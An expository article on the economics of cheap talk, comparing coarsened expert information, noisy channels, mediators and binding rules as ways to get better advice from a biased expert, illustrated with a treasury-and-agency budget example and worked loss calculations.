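# Noisy channels, mediators and binding rules as alternatives to limiting what a biased expert knows

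## Why a biased expert's advice loses detail, and four ways to change that

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send, bind no one and contain nothing the listener can check. Much professional advice takes this form. For example, a treasury may set the budget of a programme run by a spending agency. The treasury asks the agency how much money the programme can put to good use locally, because only the agency knows. But both sides know that the agency wants a somewhat larger budget than the treasury would choose with the same knowledge. Jain and Roy (2026) apply the theory of cheap talk to budgets of this kind in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. In their version, the extra amount the agency wants grows when the economic outlook improves. The simpler case, in which that amount stays the same, is enough to show why the agency's advice loses detail.

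The agency is a biased expert, and the treasury is a decision-maker who depends on it. The expert conveys less information than it has, even though both would gain, on average, if it conveyed more. The decision-maker cannot remove the bias by argument but can change the conditions under which the expert gives advice.

### The standard model

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set up the game from which most later work starts, and which economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel model. An expert observes a fact, the state, and sends a message. The decision-maker reads it and takes an action that affects them both. Applied work mostly uses one special case, the standard model, in which the state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and each party suffers a loss equal to the square of a distance:

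- the decision-maker loses (a − θ)², so her best action a is θ itself;
- the expert loses (a − θ − b)², so the expert's favourite action is θ + b.

The number b is the bias. In the budget case, let 1 stand for $100 million and let b be 0.1. The right budget is then between nothing and $100 million, and the agency always wants $10 million more than the right amount. A treasury with no advice does best to grant $50 million, the average need. Its expected squared error is 1/12, or 0.0833, which corresponds to a typical miss of about $29 million.

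Suppose the agency reported its need exactly and the treasury believed it. An agency that needed $40 million would then ask for $50 million, the amount it prefers, and get it. Subtracting $10 million from every request would not help, because the agency would then add $20 million. More generally, if each state produced its own message, the treasury could infer the state θ from the message and would grant θ. The agency would then do better to send the message for θ + b. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side wants to depart, so no equilibrium of this game reveals the state exactly.

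Vaguer messages can hold up where exact ones fail. If the agency can say only "low" or "high", exaggeration means a jump to a much larger budget, and for an agency with a small need that jump overshoots even its own wishes. Sobel and Crawford showed that every equilibrium has this shape: the expert divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval the state lies in. (Their existence theorem is correct, though Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a sound one.)

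The position of the boundaries follows from one condition. Take three neighbouring boundaries, t₀ < t₁ < t₂. On hearing that the state lies between t₀ and t₁, the decision-maker chooses the midpoint, (t₀ + t₁)/2, and for the next interval she chooses (t₁ + t₂)/2. An expert whose state is exactly t₁ must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise experts with states just to one side would all switch, and the boundary would move. Since losses depend only on distance, indifference means that the expert's favourite action, t₁ + b, lies halfway between the two actions on offer:

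t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂)/4, which rearranges to t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. Advice is most precise at the bottom of the range, where the expert concedes that little is needed, and gets steadily vaguer towards the top.

This growth limits how many messages there can be. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and that total must equal 1. So ℓ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1). The first interval has a positive length only if

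b < 1/(2N(N − 1)).

Two messages require a bias below 1/4, three require a bias below 1/12, and four require a bias below 1/24. If the bias is 1/4 or above, the expert can convey nothing.

The loss comes out of the same lengths. Within an interval of length ℓ the decision-maker's expected squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so her total loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12. Substituting the lengths gives

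loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal, and it rises with the square of the bias.

At b = 0.1 the agency can sustain two messages but not three, since 0.1 lies between 1/12 and 1/4. The first interval has length 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the second 0.7. In the budget case, the agency in effect says either "under $30 million" and receives $15 million, or "over $30 million" and receives $65 million. An agency that needs exactly $30 million would like $40 million, which is $25 million from either grant, so it is indifferent between the two messages. The treasury's loss is 1/48 + 0.01 = 37/1200, or 0.0308, and its typical miss is about $18 million, down from $29 million with no advice. The agency knew the figure exactly, so none of the remaining error comes from its ignorance.

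The same formulas give the outcome at other levels of conflict.

| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | Shortest and longest interval | Decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 and 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.533 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 and 0.700 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 and 0.900 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.0833 |

### Babbling, and the choice among equilibria

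These losses assume that the two parties use as many messages as the bias allows, but they may use fewer. If the treasury ignores the agency's messages, the agency has no reason to make them informative, and the treasury is then right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling, and Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, note that every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. The standard model has exactly one equilibrium for each number of messages, from one (babbling) up to the maximum. At b = 0.1 the maximum is two, and the loss is 0.0833 with babbling and 0.0308 with two messages.

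Before the state is known, both parties prefer the equilibrium with more messages. Vagueness doesn't get the expert more on average, because the decision-maker responds to each message with the average state it implies, and her errors cancel out. Averaged over all states, the agency's budget is $50 million whether it babbles or informs. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) show in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the decision-maker's loss equals the uncertainty that remains after the message, and the expert's loss equals that same uncertainty plus b². The b² term is the same in every equilibrium, so the agency's inability to speak credibly hurts it as much as it hurts the treasury. At b = 0.1, for example, the agency loses 0.0933 under babbling and 0.0408 with two messages.

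Once the expert has seen the state, that agreement breaks down. An agency that needs $40 million wants $50 million, which is what it gets under babbling, while the two-message equilibrium gives it $65 million. Chen and colleagues therefore do not find the shared preference beforehand a compelling reason to expect the informative outcome. They propose a different test, "no incentive to separate", which requires that an expert in the lowest state not wish he could prove it. An agency with zero need would like $10 million. If it could prove its need was zero, it would get nothing, which is $10 million too little. Babbling gives it $50 million, which is $40 million too much, so it would rather prove its need, and babbling fails the test. The two-message equilibrium passes because it gives the agency $15 million, only $5 million too much. In the standard model, only the equilibrium with the most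 messages can pass.

Chen and colleagues support the test by altering the game slightly, so that either experts lose a little by lying or a few experts are simply honest and a few decision-makers simply credulous. As the alteration shrinks, the equilibria in which experts send higher messages in higher states approach ones that pass the test. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same selection by requiring that experts send higher messages in higher states and that decision-makers respond to higher messages with higher actions. Under those conditions, both the repeated elimination of dominated strategies and a simple process of learning lead to a single informative equilibrium. These results are good reasons to use 0.0308 as the benchmark at b = 0.1, but not a guarantee, because each argument restricts how people may use messages.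 Jain and Roy, who adopt the same benchmark, acknowledge that babbling remains possible after every public report in their model.

### Four places to intervene

In cheap talk, the expert learns everything about the state and sends a message to the decision-maker without going through a third party. The message arrives intact, and she then does whatever looks best to her. Each of the four methods changes one of these conditions, and each depends on somebody keeping a promise that cheap talk does not require.

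Coarsening changes what the expert learns. The treasury might let the agency learn about local conditions only through a survey that sorts districts into a few broad bands. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, calls this informational control and defines it as restricting the precision of the expert's information without learning its content. An agency that cannot tell a need of $28 million from one of $32 million cannot pass one off as the other. The method works only if the agency has no private way of filling in the detail. The treasury makes no promise about how it will respond to the advice.

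A noisy channel leaves the expert fully informed but interferes with the message. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies a channel with noise level ε. The expert's message arrives as sent with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, the decision-maker instead receives a random message that is unrelated to the state or to what the expert sent, and she cannot tell which has happened. The paper shows that a suitable amount of noise can leave both parties better off. The promise here concerns the noise level, which someone has to fix before the expert speaks. Neither side may lower it afterwards, whether by marking the genuine messages or by sending them again through a less noisy channel. The decision-maker will be tempted to do so, because once she has a message she would always like to know whether it is real.

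With a mediator, the expert reports in confidence to a third party, who then recommends an action to the decision-maker. For example, an independent budget office could mediate between an agency and the treasury. The mediator follows a published procedure that may be random, so the same report can lead to different recommendations, and the decision-maker may refuse any of them. Goltsman and colleagues describe the workable procedures through two conditions. The truth-telling constraint requires that the expert, in every state, does no better by misreporting to the mediator. The obedience constraint requires that the decision-maker wants to follow each recommendation after hearing it. In the standard model, this means a recommendation of y must equal the average state when the mediator recommends y. They can ignore more elaborate procedures because of a general theorem, the revelation principle,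 which shows that a truthful and obeyed procedure can achieve anything those could. The arrangement relies on the mediator's promises to randomize as announced and keep the report secret. If the treasury could read the agency's report to the budget office, it would act on the report instead of the recommendation, and the agency would be back in the original game without a mediator.

Under arbitration, the decision-maker commits in advance to a rule that turns each report into an action, or into a lottery over actions, and she must carry out the result. Only the truth-telling constraint remains, because she has given up the right to disobey. Goltsman and colleagues picture a third party who announces a binding decision, but the mathematics is the same if she is bound by a statute or a contract. Her promise is hard to keep. Suppose the rule grants the agency whatever it asks for, up to a ceiling.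 When the agency asks for $40 million, the treasury can infer that the true need is $30 million and would like to grant that instead. If the agency expects the treasury to grant less than it asks for, it will inflate its request, and the rule will fail.

Three of the methods can be ranked. A mediator can imitate a noisy channel by scrambling reports with the same probabilities, and a binding rule can impose anything a mediator could successfully recommend. The best mediator can therefore do at least as well as the best noisy channel, and the best binding rule at least as well as the best mediator. How much better each does depends on the size of the bias. Coarsening falls outside this ranking because it changes what the expert knows, and therefore which lies the expert can tell.

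Binding also changes how the two parties' interests relate. Under coarsening, noise and mediation, the decision-maker responds with her best estimate of the state. Before the state is known, the expert's expected loss therefore exceeds hers by exactly b², so the two agree on which version of the method is best. She can also ignore everything she hears, so babbling is still an equilibrium under all three. A binding rule removes that freedom and can prescribe actions that differ from her best estimate. Goltsman and colleagues point out that the b² relation then fails, so the best rule for the decision-maker need not be the one the expert would choose.

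## The case for limiting what the expert knows

An expert with coarser information can't tell small lies. An agency that knows its need to the dollar can ask for slightly too much. Suppose it knows only which of five $20 million bands its need falls in, from zero to $100 million. It can still lie, but the smallest lie moves the budget by $20 million. An agency that wants only $10 million more than the right amount gains nothing by telling that lie.

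*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example from the art market. A piece is equally likely to be an original, a good fake that almost nobody could detect, or a bad fake that a specialist would spot. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying either fake. The seller gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake, but loses 5 from selling a bad one because it damages her reputation. If she can tell the fakes apart, she would pass off every good fake as an original. A buyer who trusted her would lose 2 on average, so no sale takes place. If she can tell only whether a piece is an original, she would lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so she recommends only originals. The buyer believes her, and each gains 1/3 on average.

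The effect also appears in the Crawford–Sobel model. Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, showed that the decision-maker gets the best information when the expert's own information is imperfect, so improving what the expert knows can leave the decision-maker worse informed. They suggest that this might apply to equity analysts, who advise investors on what a firm is worth.

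### The spacing condition

Call each band a cell. Suppose the expert learns that the state lies in a cell whose average is m. If the decision-maker believes his report, she chooses m. His expected loss from any action a is (a − m − b)² plus a term that no action can change, so his favourite action is m + b, and an honest report misses it by b. If the next cell up has average m′, claiming that cell misses it by the distance between m′ and m + b. Honesty is at least as good when m′ − m − b ≥ b, which means

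m′ − m ≥ 2b.

Neighbouring cell averages must therefore lie at least 2b apart. Bigger exaggerations then overshoot the expert's preferred action by more, and understating the state moves the action away from it. In the standard model the average of a cell is its midpoint, so neighbouring averages lie half the two cells' combined length apart. Any two neighbouring cells must therefore have a combined length of at least 4b, the condition Ivanov (2015) derives in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*.

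Under cheap talk, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, because a fully informed expert knows when the state lies close to a boundary. An expert who knows only which cell contains the state bases his choice only on the cell's average, so the cells can all be the same length.

At b = 0.1, five cells of length 0.2 have averages of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These averages are 0.2 apart, exactly 2b, so the expert reports honestly. The decision-maker's loss is 0.2²/12 = 1/300, or 0.0033, compared with 37/1200, or 0.0308, under cheap talk. In the budget case, the treasury's typical miss falls from about $18 million to about $6 million. The agency's loss falls by the same amount as the decision-maker's, from 0.0408 to 0.0133. All of the remaining error comes from the agency's ignorance.

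No other set of intervals does better than five equal ones at this bias. Six intervals would form three neighbouring pairs, each at least 0.4 long, and their total length of at least 1.2 would exceed the range of 1. Among sets of five, equal lengths give the smallest loss.

Coarsening the expert's information reduces the loss by a larger proportion when the bias b is smaller. When 1/(2b) is a whole number, the designer can use that many cells of length 2b, and the loss is (2b)²/12 = b²/3. Ivanov also gives b²/3 as the approximate loss for small biases, and at b = 0.1 the loss is exactly 1/300. The cheap-talk loss for small biases is about b/3, so coarsening multiplies the loss by roughly b. At b = 0.01, using fifty cells reduces the loss from 0.0033 to 0.000033.

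Equal cells are not always best. At b = 0.2, neighbouring cells must have a combined length of at least 0.8. Three equal cells don't meet this condition, because any two of them cover only 0.67. Two equal cells do, and give a loss of 1/48 (0.0208). Cells of length 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 also meet it, with averages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and their loss is lower, at (0.008 + 0.216 + 0.008)/12 = 0.0193. The wide middle cell adds to the loss, but separating the extremes reduces it by more. Cheap talk at the same bias gives a loss of 0.0608. Above a bias of about 0.202, the end cells become too short to be worth having, and two halves are the best set of intervals. This agrees with Ivanov's figure of 1/48 for a bias of 3/14 (about 0.214).

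### Where the benefit stops

Suppose the expert receives one of two signals, and the lower one arrives with probability p. The average state given the lower signal is lowest when that signal covers the states from 0 to p, which gives p/2. The average given the higher signal is highest when that signal covers the rest, which gives (1 + p)/2. The difference is 1/2 for every p, so no two-signal design can put the averages more than 1/2 apart, even if it assigns signals at random.

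Using more than two signals does not allow truth-telling at a larger bias. If two neighbouring signals in a longer list had averages 2b apart, the designer could merge everything below the gap into one signal and everything above it into another, and the averages of the two merged signals would still be at least 2b apart. Truth-telling therefore requires 2b ≤ 1/2, so coarsening achieves nothing once b exceeds 1/4.

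Cheap talk also fails at a bias of 1/4, but it weakens gradually and conveys almost nothing just below that point. With coarsening, the loss at a bias of exactly 1/4 is 1/48, a quarter of the loss with no advice, and above 1/4 it jumps to the full 1/12. A designer who is unsure of the bias should therefore choose cells that would still work if the bias were somewhat larger than expected. The five cells that suit a bias of 0.1 stop working at 0.11, because the gaps would then have to be 0.22. Four equal cells work for any bias up to 0.125, and their loss of 0.0052 is still about a sixth of the cheap-talk loss at 0.1.

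### Compared with handing over the decision

A decision-maker who cannot get detailed advice might let the expert decide. A fully informed expert chooses θ + b, so the decision-maker loses b² in every state. At b = 0.1 that is 0.01, well below the cheap-talk loss of 0.0308, and Dessein (2002) had shown that delegation beats communication whenever the two parties' preferences are not too far apart. In *Informational control and organizational design*, Ivanov reversed that ranking by letting the decision-maker control the precision of the expert's information. With cells of length 2b, as calculated above, her loss is b²/3, a third of what she would lose by delegating. Ivanov also finds that control and delegation can be complements or substitutes, depending on how far she can restrict the expert's actions.

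Full delegation is a weak benchmark, because a decision-maker can also delegate within limits. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (2015) reports that a single round of coarsening the expert's information also beats the best form of delegation to a fully informed expert at every bias below 1/4. It therefore beats the best mediator too, since a mediator can do no better than the best binding rule.

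### Designs that go beyond intervals

Cells need not be intervals. According to Jain and Roy, Ambrus and Zhao (2026) showed that signals that pool non-adjacent states can help even in the standard model. Such signals sort the states less cleanly, but they can widen gaps that are slightly too small.

Take a bias of $13 million, so that averages must lie at least $26 million apart. Four intervals cannot satisfy this, because their combined length would have to be at least 8b, or 1.04. The best set of intervals is three equal cells, with a loss of 0.0093. Now let the designer use four labels:

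- the first covers needs below $22 million, and the fourth covers needs above $78 million;
- the second covers $22 million to $50 million, and the third covers $50 million to $78 million, except that needs of $42–44 million carry the third label and needs of $56–58 million carry the second.

Without that exchange, the averages would be $11 million, $36 million, $64 million and $89 million, and the two outer gaps would each be only $25 million. The exchange moves the middle averages to $37 million and $63 million, making every gap exactly $26 million. The loss falls to 0.0069, a quarter below the lowest loss possible with intervals. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) credits separate 2022 papers by Kreutzkamp and Lou with showing that the best designs have this general form, in which two signals may share one range of states.

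A larger gain comes from letting the expert learn in stages and report after each one. In Ivanov's 2015 design, the tests start with the highest cutoff and work down. If the agency's bias is $10 million, the first test could show only whether its need exceeds $90 million. Later tests would use cutoffs of $80 million, $70 million and so on down to $40 million, with a last one at $20 million. An agency that gets a "yes" on the first test reports it and receives $95 million. It would like more, but no larger budget is available. An agency that gets a "no" could falsely report a "yes", but it knows only that its need is below $90 million, with an average of $45 million, so $95 million is far more than it wants. A false "yes" would also fix its budget before it had learned anything more precise, so it does better to report honestly and wait for the next test.

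These seven tests give a loss of 0.0018, about half that of the five cells. As the steps get finer, the loss approaches 4b³/3, or 0.0013. The treasury does not have to bind itself to the schedule, because if it ordered a more revealing test than planned, the agency could respond by babbling from then on, and the treasury would gain nothing. Ivanov's calculation assumes that tests are free, though. If each one is costly enough, a single round with more cells may be better.

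Krähmer (2021) adds secrecy. As Lyu and Suen describe the model, the decision-maker cross-checks the expert's reports by choosing privately and at random among several ways of informing the expert. In a simple version, the treasury secretly tosses a coin to decide whether red or blue means a need above $50 million, and the agency then receives a card of one colour. Misreporting the colour does not raise the agency's budget on average. It only gives the agency $75 million when its need is low and $25 million when its need is high. However large its bias, the agency prefers the honest outcome, so the 1/4 limit no longer applies. The treasury must, however, keep the code from the agency until the agency has reported.

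### What the designer must control

All of these designs assume that someone can set the precision of the expert's information without seeing its content. If the treasury could read the survey results, it would not need the agency's report. Ivanov's example is weapons procurement, where Congress sets the budget and the military wants to spend more than Congress would. The right budget depends on the highest temperature at which a weapon works. Congress could choose the temperature for each field test without seeing the result, which the military would observe and report.

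The designer also needs to control what kind of imprecise information the expert gets, because imprecision alone does not guarantee better advice. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2011) study an expert who learns by running n trials, each of which succeeds with probability θ. His possible estimates lie 1/(n + 2) apart, and he reports them all honestly only if b(n + 2) ≤ 1/2, which is the same 2b condition as before. At b = 0.1, that allows at most three trials. With three trials the expert is honest, but the decision-maker's loss is 1/30, or 0.0333, slightly worse than under cheap talk with an expert who knows everything. The loss is higher because three trials cannot rule out any part of the range of states, whereas learning which of five cells contains the state would confine it to a narrow band.

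The other assumption is that the expert cannot learn more than the design allows. This is harder to ensure, whether the expert is a human or an AI. Suppose the agency secretly learns its exact need while the treasury still trusts the five bands. An agency that needs $55 million would like $65 million. Reporting its true band would get it $50 million and reporting the next band up would get it $70 million, so it reports the higher one. Every agency whose need falls in the upper half of a band does the same, except in the top band. The treasury's loss rises from 0.0033 to 0.0113, while the agency's falls from 0.0133 to 0.0053.

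If the treasury finds out, it will stop believing the bands, and the two will return to cheap talk, where both do worse than under coarsening. The agency would therefore agree in advance to stay ignorant if it could prove that it had done so, but it is tempted to look once the treasury trusts it. Lyu and Suen identify the same temptation in a model where the expert publicly commits to what he will learn. Without that commitment, an equilibrium must also ensure that he cannot gain by learning more, and this extra condition can lower even his own payoff.

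Argenziano and colleagues point out that an expert who pays for his own information has little reason to buy detail that he will not pass on. If he learns in secret, extra knowledge is also of limited use to him, because the decision-maker interprets his messages as if he had run the number of trials she expected. If she can observe how much he learns, she can deter him more strongly, because she can ignore his advice if he learns too much.

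## The case for a noisy channel

With a noisy channel, the expert already knows the state exactly, so he has nothing left to learn in secret. The gain comes instead from making his messages less reliable.

### Myerson's pigeon

Blume and colleagues trace the idea to *Game Theory* (1991), a textbook by the economist Roger Myerson, in which an expert can send word by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. Myerson (1987), in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, had already analysed a game, due to Farrell, in which communication of any substance requires some noise. A later handbook chapter, Myerson (1994), in *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility*, has an example with two equally likely states and three actions. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) reports its payoffs, with the expert's first and the decision-maker's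 second:

| | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

With no information, the decision-maker expects 2 from Y and 1.5 from either X or Z, so she chooses Y. The expert then gets 1 on average.

A reliable messenger does not improve on this. In state A the expert likes X best and Z least, so he sends whichever message gets the response closest to X. Any other message could come only from an expert in state B, and the decision-maker would answer it with Z. But the expert also likes Z least in state B, so he would copy the message sent in state A, and she would learn nothing from the messages.

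Now suppose the expert has only the pigeon. He sends it in state A and keeps it at home in state B. If it arrives, the decision-maker knows that the state is A and chooses X. If it doesn't, either the state is B or the pigeon died on the way, and the probability of A is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. Her expected payoff is then 2 from Y or Z and 1 from X, so Y is a best response.

The expert has no reason to change his behaviour either. In state A, he gets 1 on average from sending the pigeon and 0 from keeping it. In state B, he gets 2 from keeping it and 1.5 from sending it. His expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, and hers from 2 to 2.25.

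In state B, the expert benefits from the pigeon's unreliability. If pigeons always arrived, the decision maker would infer state B from silence and choose Z. Because some pigeons die, she compromises on Y, which is what he wants. This equilibrium fails if pigeons arrive more than half the time, because silence then lowers her probability of A below 1/3 and she switches to Z.

### Noise in the standard model

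Blume and colleagues added noise to the Crawford–Sobel model. The expert sends a number between 0 and 1. With probability ε, an error replaces that number with a random one without the decision-maker's knowledge.

The expert can ignore the noise when he chooses a message, because his choice makes no difference if an error occurs. He therefore picks the message that would serve him best if it arrived. An expert at the boundary between two messages has a favourite action halfway between the decision maker's two responses, which is the same condition as under cheap talk.

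Noise does change her responses. Suppose a genuine message would place the state in an interval with midpoint m, and she thinks the message has a probability μ of being an error. Her best action is then (1 − μ)m + μ/2. The chance of an error moves her action towards 1/2, the action she would take with no advice. After a low message, this raises her action towards what the expert wants, so he has less reason to exaggerate. It also lowers her action after a high message, moving it further from what he wants.

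The expert can use the available numbers in a way that keeps the helpful pull and removes the harmful one. In what the paper calls front-loading, an expert whose information falls in the lowest interval picks a number at random from almost the whole range, while each higher interval has a single number of its own. A random error has no chance of landing exactly on one of those few numbers, so the decision-maker knows that they are genuine, and every error looks like a message from the lowest interval.

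In the budget case with b = 0.1, let the noise level be 1/126, or about 0.8%. The agency can now sustain three messages, where cheap talk allowed two:

- an agency that needs less than $4 million sends "low", and the treasury grants $10 million;
- an agency that needs between $4 million and $32 million sends "middle", and the treasury grants $18 million;
- an agency that needs more than $32 million sends "high", and the treasury grants $66 million.

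The last two grants are the midpoints of their intervals. The midpoint of the lowest interval is $2 million, but some "low" messages are errors. The treasury receives a genuine "low" message with probability (125/126) × 0.04 = 5/126 and a false one with probability 1/126, so one in six is false. The weighted average is therefore (5 × $2 million + 1 × $50 million) / 6 = $10 million.

Both boundaries hold. An agency that needs $4 million would like $14 million, halfway between $10 million and $18 million. An agency that needs $32 million would like $42 million, halfway between $18 million and $66 million.

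The treasury's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and the agency's falls by the same amount, from 0.0408 to 0.0400. Blume and colleagues divide the change into three parts:

| Step | Effect on the loss | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, with one cut-off at 0.30 | | 0.0308 |
| The expert reports in three intervals instead of two | −0.0028 | 0.0280 |
| Some messages go astray, but the decision-maker knows which | +0.0004 | 0.0285 |
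| She cannot tell which messages went astray | +0.0015 | 0.0300 |

At this bias, the largest harm from noise therefore comes from her uncertainty about which messages to believe, rather than from the information that errors destroy. She cannot remove that uncertainty and keep the gain, because if she could spot the errors, she would grant $2 million after a genuine "low", and no agency would send "low".

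The improvement is only about 3%, and the losses fall unevenly. Under this scheme, an agency that needs $90 million gets $66 million if its message arrives and $10 million if it goes astray.

### Advice where cheap talk conveys nothing

The argument for noise is stronger when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2. In that range, neither cheap talk nor a single round of advice from an expert with coarsened information conveys anything.

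At b = 0.3 the agency wants $30 million more than the right amount. Let the noise level be 7/52, or about 13.5%, and let the agency send "low" if its need is below 2/15 ($13.3 million) and "high" otherwise. The treasury receives "low" a quarter of the time, and 7 of every 13 of those messages are errors. Weighting the two possibilities gives

(6/13) × (1/15) + (7/13) × (1/2) = 0.30,

so it grants $30 million. After "high" it grants the midpoint of the upper interval, 17/30, or $56.7 million. An agency at the boundary needs $13.3 million and would like $43.3 million. Each grant misses that by $13.3 million, so the agency is indifferent, as equilibrium requires. The treasury's loss is 0.07, compared with 0.0833 with no advice.

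Noise extends the range of biases that allow communication because it raises the grant that follows a "low" message when hardly any agencies send one. Under cheap talk, if only agencies with almost no need sent "low", the treasury would grant almost nothing after that message and about $50 million after the other. An agency with no need prefers the smaller grant only if its favourite budget, which equals its bias b, is below the midpoint of $25 million, so b must be below 1/4. With front-loaded noise, almost every "low" message would be an error if so few agencies sent it, so the treasury would grant about $50 million after either message. The midpoint is then $50 million, and an agency with no need prefers the slightly smaller grant whenever b is below 1/2. The group that sends "low" grows until the agency at its edge is indifferent between the two grants.

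Blume and colleagues prove that this works at any noise level above zero and below one. The decision-maker always chooses her best response to what she hears, so even poor information leaves her better off than cheap talk that conveys none. At b = 0.3, for example, a channel that replaced half of all messages with random ones would still reduce her loss to 0.0756. Once b reaches 1/2, every expert wants at least the action the decision-maker would take without advice, and noise cannot help.

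### The best noise level

For front-loaded equilibria, Blume and colleagues calculate the noise level that minimizes the loss. Let N be the number 1/√(2b), rounded up to a whole number. The expert uses N messages, and the lowest interval ends at

θ₁ = (1 − 2b(N − 1)²)/(2N − 1).

The noise level that produces this cut-off is

ε* = (1 − 2b(N − 1)²)(2bN² − 1) / [4N(N − 1)(1 − b − b²N(N − 1))].

The loss is then b(1 − b)/3, the lowest any mediator can achieve. At b = 0.1, N is 3 and the formula gives 0.16/20.16 = 1/126, the level used above.

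| Bias (b) | Messages | First cut-off | Best noise level | Loss with noise | Loss under cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.014 | 0.14% | 0.0158 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.040 | 0.79% | 0.0300 | 0.0308 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.200 | 6.25% | 0.0533 | 0.0608 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.133 | 13.5% | 0.0700 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.067 | 19.6% | 0.0800 | 0.0833 |

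In every row, the decision-maker's response to the lowest message equals b, the favourite action of an expert in state 0. This explains why the best noise level rises and falls. Under cheap talk, the response to the lowest message can be below or above b. At b = 0.2, it is 0.05, so even an expert in state 0 wants a higher action. Alonso and Rantakari (2022), in *The art of brevity*, call communication too precise in such cases. Noise raises the action, which brings the two parties' wishes closer together in low states and reduces the incentive to exaggerate. At b = 0.1, the response is 0.15, which is more than an expert in state 0 wants, and noise allows a new message below the existing one. In both cases, once the response to the lowest message reaches b, more noise would push it above what the expert in state 0 wants.

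At some biases, cheap talk already gets the lowest message exactly right. When b = 1/(2N²), the shortest of N cheap-talk intervals has length

1/N − 2b(N − 1) = 1/N − (N − 1)/N² = 1/N².

When the bias b equals 1/(2N²) for a whole number N, the midpoint of the lowest cheap-talk interval is also b. At a bias of 1/8, for instance, the two intervals have lengths 1/4 and 3/4, and the decision-maker responds to "low" with 1/8. Noise cannot improve on this outcome, so the best level of noise is zero. The same is true at 1/18, 1/32 and so on. At every other bias below 1/2, a small enough amount of noise makes both parties better off.

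When noise adds no message, it helps by making the intervals more even. At a bias of 0.2, the two cheap-talk intervals have lengths 0.1 and 0.9. The best noise level changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, which gives the decision-maker more information.

### Setting the level wrongly

When the bias is small, too much noise is worse than none. At b = 0.1, the three-message equilibrium beats cheap talk only when the noise level is below about 2.5%. At 5%, its loss is 0.0331. Another equilibrium might do better at 5%, since Blume and colleagues could not find the best one for an arbitrary noise level.

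A mistake about the bias matters less with a noisy channel than with coarsening, where the five cells designed for a bias of 0.1 fail at 0.11. The noise level designed for 0.1 still gives a loss of 0.0327 at 0.11, slightly below the cheap-talk loss of 0.0329. The two parties only have to adjust the cut-offs, which they can do if both know the true bias when they talk.

A more serious difficulty is that noise creates a continuum of equilibria, where there would otherwise be one for each number of messages. This happens because each way of dividing the numbers among the intervals leads to different cut-offs. Front-loading is only one of these ways, and both parties have to understand that they are using it.

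Finer reports do not necessarily make an equilibrium better. If the noise level is above 2b/(1 + √(2b))², there are equilibria in which experts in low states reveal the state exactly. They do so because the decision-maker, allowing for errors, raises her response by exactly b, which gives them what they want. But at b = 0.1 that threshold is about 9.5%, twelve times the best noise level, and the highest states are still bunched together.

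### Other sources of noise

The channel can lose messages instead of scrambling them if an expert in the lowest interval stays silent. In the budget case with b = 0.1, an agency that needs less than $4 million would submit nothing, and every other agency would submit one of two forms. If each form had a 1 in 126 chance of going missing, a treasury that received nothing would grant $10 million, as before. This applies the logic of the pigeon example to the standard model, and a lost form is easier to picture in an office than a random number that replaces a message.

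No one has to set the noise level precisely. Blume and colleagues also study a channel in which the error rate varies continuously from one message to the next. Experts in the higher intervals choose messages with error rates close to ε*, and experts in the lowest interval use all the others. As long as the range of error rates includes ε*, the parties can get as close as they like to the loss of b(1 − b)/3, even if most of the messages are very unreliable. The expert needs a suitable selection of channels and a decision-maker who knows how unreliable each one is.

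Doubt about whether the expert knows anything can have the same effect as a noisy channel. In a model by Austen-Smith (1994), which Blume and colleagues compare with their own, the expert may or may not have learned the state and can speak only if he has. An informed expert stays silent when the state is low, and the decision-maker cannot tell him from an uninformed one. The decision-maker therefore responds to silence with a higher action than if only low states produced it, and informative advice becomes possible at biases that would otherwise rule it out.

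Two people can also create the uncertainty by talking. In Krishna and Morgan (2004), the expert first reveals which of two ranges contains the state, while both parties exchange random messages that determine whether the meeting counts as a success. Neither can influence the odds, and the expert says more only after a success. For biases below 1/8, this achieves the same loss as the best noise level. It works because the expert dislikes risk and will concede more at the start when he does not know whether he will get to say more later. Blume and colleagues note that noise can help even without this dislike of risk, when losses grow in proportion to the distance from the ideal action rather than its square.

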